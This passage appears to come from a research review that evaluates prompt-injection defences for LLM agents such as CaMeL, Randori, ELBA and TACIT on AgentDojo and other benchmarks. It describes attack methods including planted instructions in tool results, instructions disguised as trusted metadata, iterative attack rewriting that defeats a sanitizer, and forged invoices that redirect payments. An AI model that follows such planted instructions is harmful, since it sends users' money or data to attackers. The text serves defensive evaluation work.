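Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack by whether a fixed plan rules out the attack. It does in 97 pairs, for example when the attacker wants a payment but the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan's own steps could be enough to carry out the attack. Isolation alone should therefore stop about two-thirds of the banking attacks before any policy runs.

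They then ran CaMeL on these pairs with and without its policies, and compared it with Randori, their own banking agent, which always enforces labels but allows endorsement. They tried each pair three times, but some CaMeL runs did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks that needed a step outside the plan | Successful attacks that the plan's steps could carry out |
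|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |

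Garby and colleagues report the number of attacks resisted, so "138/141" for CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5 means three attacks succeeded. The two successes that should have been impossible came from plans that interpreted a document's instructions.

With policies off, only five of 622 completed runs ended in a successful attack. Turning the policies on eliminated those successes, but CaMeL could no longer complete almost half of the tasks it had been completing. This trade-off looks poor mainly because most of the benchmark's attacks fail even without the policies, which leaves the policies very little to prevent.

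The zeros are also less precise than they look. The 141 runs in the last column are three repetitions of 47 pairs, and repeating a pair adds much less information than testing a new one. Garby and colleagues calculate that even no successful attacks on those pairs would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7.6%. Missing runs add to the uncertainty, since CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and policies off completed only 99 of the 291 runs in which the attack needed an extra step.

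Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL with them. Garby and colleagues present this as near-perfect security with almost no loss of usefulness. But Randori's policies are simpler than CaMeL's, and some of its advantage comes from endorsing values such as account numbers. A forger would falsify such values, and AgentDojo contains few forged documents that would expose the risk.

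### Assuming that the attack works

A defence can also score zero because the underlying model doesn't follow the planted instructions. *Language-Based Agent Control* compares CaMeL with ELBA, a system that checks the types and labels in programs its agents write. Both were tested on AgentDojo's 105 Slack pairs, each combining a user task with an attack, using three styles of planted instruction and four recent models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4). No attack succeeded against either system, even with security policies turned off. Turning the policies on still reduced the number of user tasks completed, from 13–17 out of 21 to 4–6 for CaMeL and from 14–18 to 8–10 for ELBA.

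The researchers then tested what would happen if the model did obey. They changed ELBA so that whenever a subagent received text containing AgentDojo's planted instruction, that text replaced its entire prompt, including its real task. The subagent then acted directly on the attacker's instruction. Across 735 runs for each model, between 15.5% and 42.2% of attacks succeeded with policies off, and none succeeded with policies on.

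AgentDojo's checker flagged 29 of 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent visited a particular web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found no security violation, because visiting a fixed address reveals none of the user's data.

The forced test is much better evidence for ELBA's policies than the original 105 pairs, because it measures what happens after the model fails. But it still covers only instruction injection, in which a compromised subagent takes extra actions with its own tools.

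### The attacks that remain

Two attacks keep appearing in the results of systems that otherwise score close to zero.

Both successful attacks on Randori used a forged bill in a file. Each pair ran three times per model, so with GPT-5.2, Randori paid the attacker in two of the three runs of this pair. The overall figure of two in 1,296 makes that look negligible because it includes hundreds of attacks that the plan already excluded. According to Garby and colleagues, the same kind of payment was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation. CaMeL's developers placed it outside their threat model.

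*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes the other attack, which occurred in tests of TACIT, a system that uses the Scala programming language's type checker to restrict what an agent's code can do. The user asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word. AgentDojo checks the agent's answer for particular text, which the quotation contained, so it recorded a successful attack. This was TACIT's only failure in 1,926 trials.

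Quoted reviews also caused CaMeL's other recorded failure, and FIDES's developers excluded a similar case from their count. Garby and colleagues argue that these cases mark the "semantic limit of information-flow defences" because they remain unsolved in four independent systems. If so, stopping them would require software to judge what a document means, which a provenance label cannot do.

This is convincing for the payment. The attacker receives the money no matter how the benchmark scores the run, and a genuine bill in the same file would carry the same label. TACIT had no successful attacks in banking, but probably only because its tool definitions put a file's contents in a protected wrapper that the payment tool does not accept. If so, TACIT cannot pay a genuine bill from the file either.

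The scoring rule better explains the hotel review case. The agent made the correct booking and accurately reported what the reviews contained. If AgentDojo had checked which hotel the agent booked or recommended, it would have recorded no attack, even with TACIT unchanged. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* also attributes the failure to string matching. This explanation would not hold if the agent had repeated the planted recommendation as its own advice.

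The agreement among the four systems is also weaker than it sounds. The payment appears in the results for CaMeL and Randori, and the review appears in those for CaMeL, TACIT and FIDES. Randori's developers tested it only on banking, which doesn't include the review. All four teams used the same benchmark, so some of the overlap reflects shared tasks and checking functions. If the semantic explanation is right, a benchmark with more forged documents should produce many more failures like the payment.

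### Faults in the benchmarks

A defence can score zero on AgentDojo and still be easy to attack. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a "sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions before an ordinary agent reads it. With GPT-4o, it cut AgentDojo's attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. They then attacked it on the Slack tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed:

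| Attack | Additional successes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's existing attack | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions disguised as trusted metadata | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A model that rewrites the attack over ten rounds, using feedback | 17.5% | 30.0% |

A plain forged invoice would probably pass through the sanitizer unchanged, since it contains no instruction to remove.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in how the benchmarks score usefulness. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the checker requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one other message fails. In other tasks, the planted text overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attack. Correcting such problems raised an undefended GPT-4o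 agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

A second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a larger fault. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, does not measure usefulness, so a defence that blocked everything would look ideal.

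They recommend that planted text should never replace information the task depends on. This makes sense for testing whether an agent ignores instructions, because the agent needs a genuine task to return to. But a forger replaces the genuine information by definition. If every benchmark followed this advice, none would include cases like the forged bill that Randori paid. Benchmarks need both documents that keep the genuine information and documents that replace it, with a separate score for each.

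Some 2026 benchmarks, including AgentPI and STEER-Bench, already test for changed values. Attacks on CaMeL-NOVA succeeded 87.8% of the time on STEER-Bench, while CaMeL's attack success rates on AgentDojo were near zero. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap shows how much the result can depend on which harms a benchmark counts.

### Designing a fairer test

To measure in-schema attacks, testers need documents whose correct final values they know. For the plumber's invoice, they could prepare four versions:

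- the genuine invoice
- the genuine invoice with a hidden instruction to return another account number
- a forged invoice with no instructions
- a genuine invoice sent after the plumber has changed banks

The last version shows whether a defence also blocks honest payments. The testers must also decide what evidence the agent can use to tell an honest payment from the forgery, such as a record of an earlier payment. If there is none, the best the agent can do is ask the user a useful question.

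The score should depend on the final values: which account received the money and how much, which branch ran, or what price the user saw in a summary. This would count the attacker's invitation to Slack as harm, but not the accurately quoted hotel review.

In a hypothetical example, three agents each process 100 genuine invoices and 100 forged ones. Half the invoices in each group name a supplier the user has paid before, and no genuine supplier has changed banks.

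| Agent's rule | Extra payments | Genuine invoices paid | Forged invoices paid | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the account on the invoice | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse any account number from an email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay if the number matches an earlier payment, otherwise ask | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

A benchmark that counted only extra payments would give all three agents a perfect security score. The table also lists questions to the user separately from blocked attacks, because users approve many unsafe actions. If the user answered yes to 40% of the third agent's questions about forged invoices, the agent would pay 40 of those invoices.

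Attackers in the test should know the schema and the question that the plan puts to the reader, and they should be able to revise their text after a failure. Many schemas are easy to guess anyway, since any plan for paying an invoice needs an account number and an amount. Testers should also run a version in which software replaces the reader's answer with the most harmful value that the schema allows. This is the dual-model equivalent of ELBA's forced test, and it makes it possible to separate two rates:

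```
harm rate = share of attacks that change the value
            × share of changed values that cause harm
```

Suppose attackers change an extracted value in 2% of attempts, and 90% of the changed values cause harm. Then only 1.8% of attempts cause harm, and the agent looks safe. A better attack that changes the value in 40% of attempts would cause harm in 36% of them, even though the agent is the same. If the agent's policies allowed only 5% of changed values to cause harm, the better attack would cause harm in just 2% of attempts. The overall share of attempts that cause harm therefore doesn't show whether an agent has strong policies or has only faced weak attacks.

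The test also needs enough different documents. To conclude with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent attacks, all of which fail. Running 47 pairs three times each gives only 141 runs, and repeated runs of the same pair are not fully independent.

Finally, testers should report unfinished runs, and they must take the attack rate and the completion rate from the same configuration. Otherwise a developer could quote CaMeL's zero successful attacks with policies on next to its 67–71% completion rate with policies off, though neither configuration achieved both.
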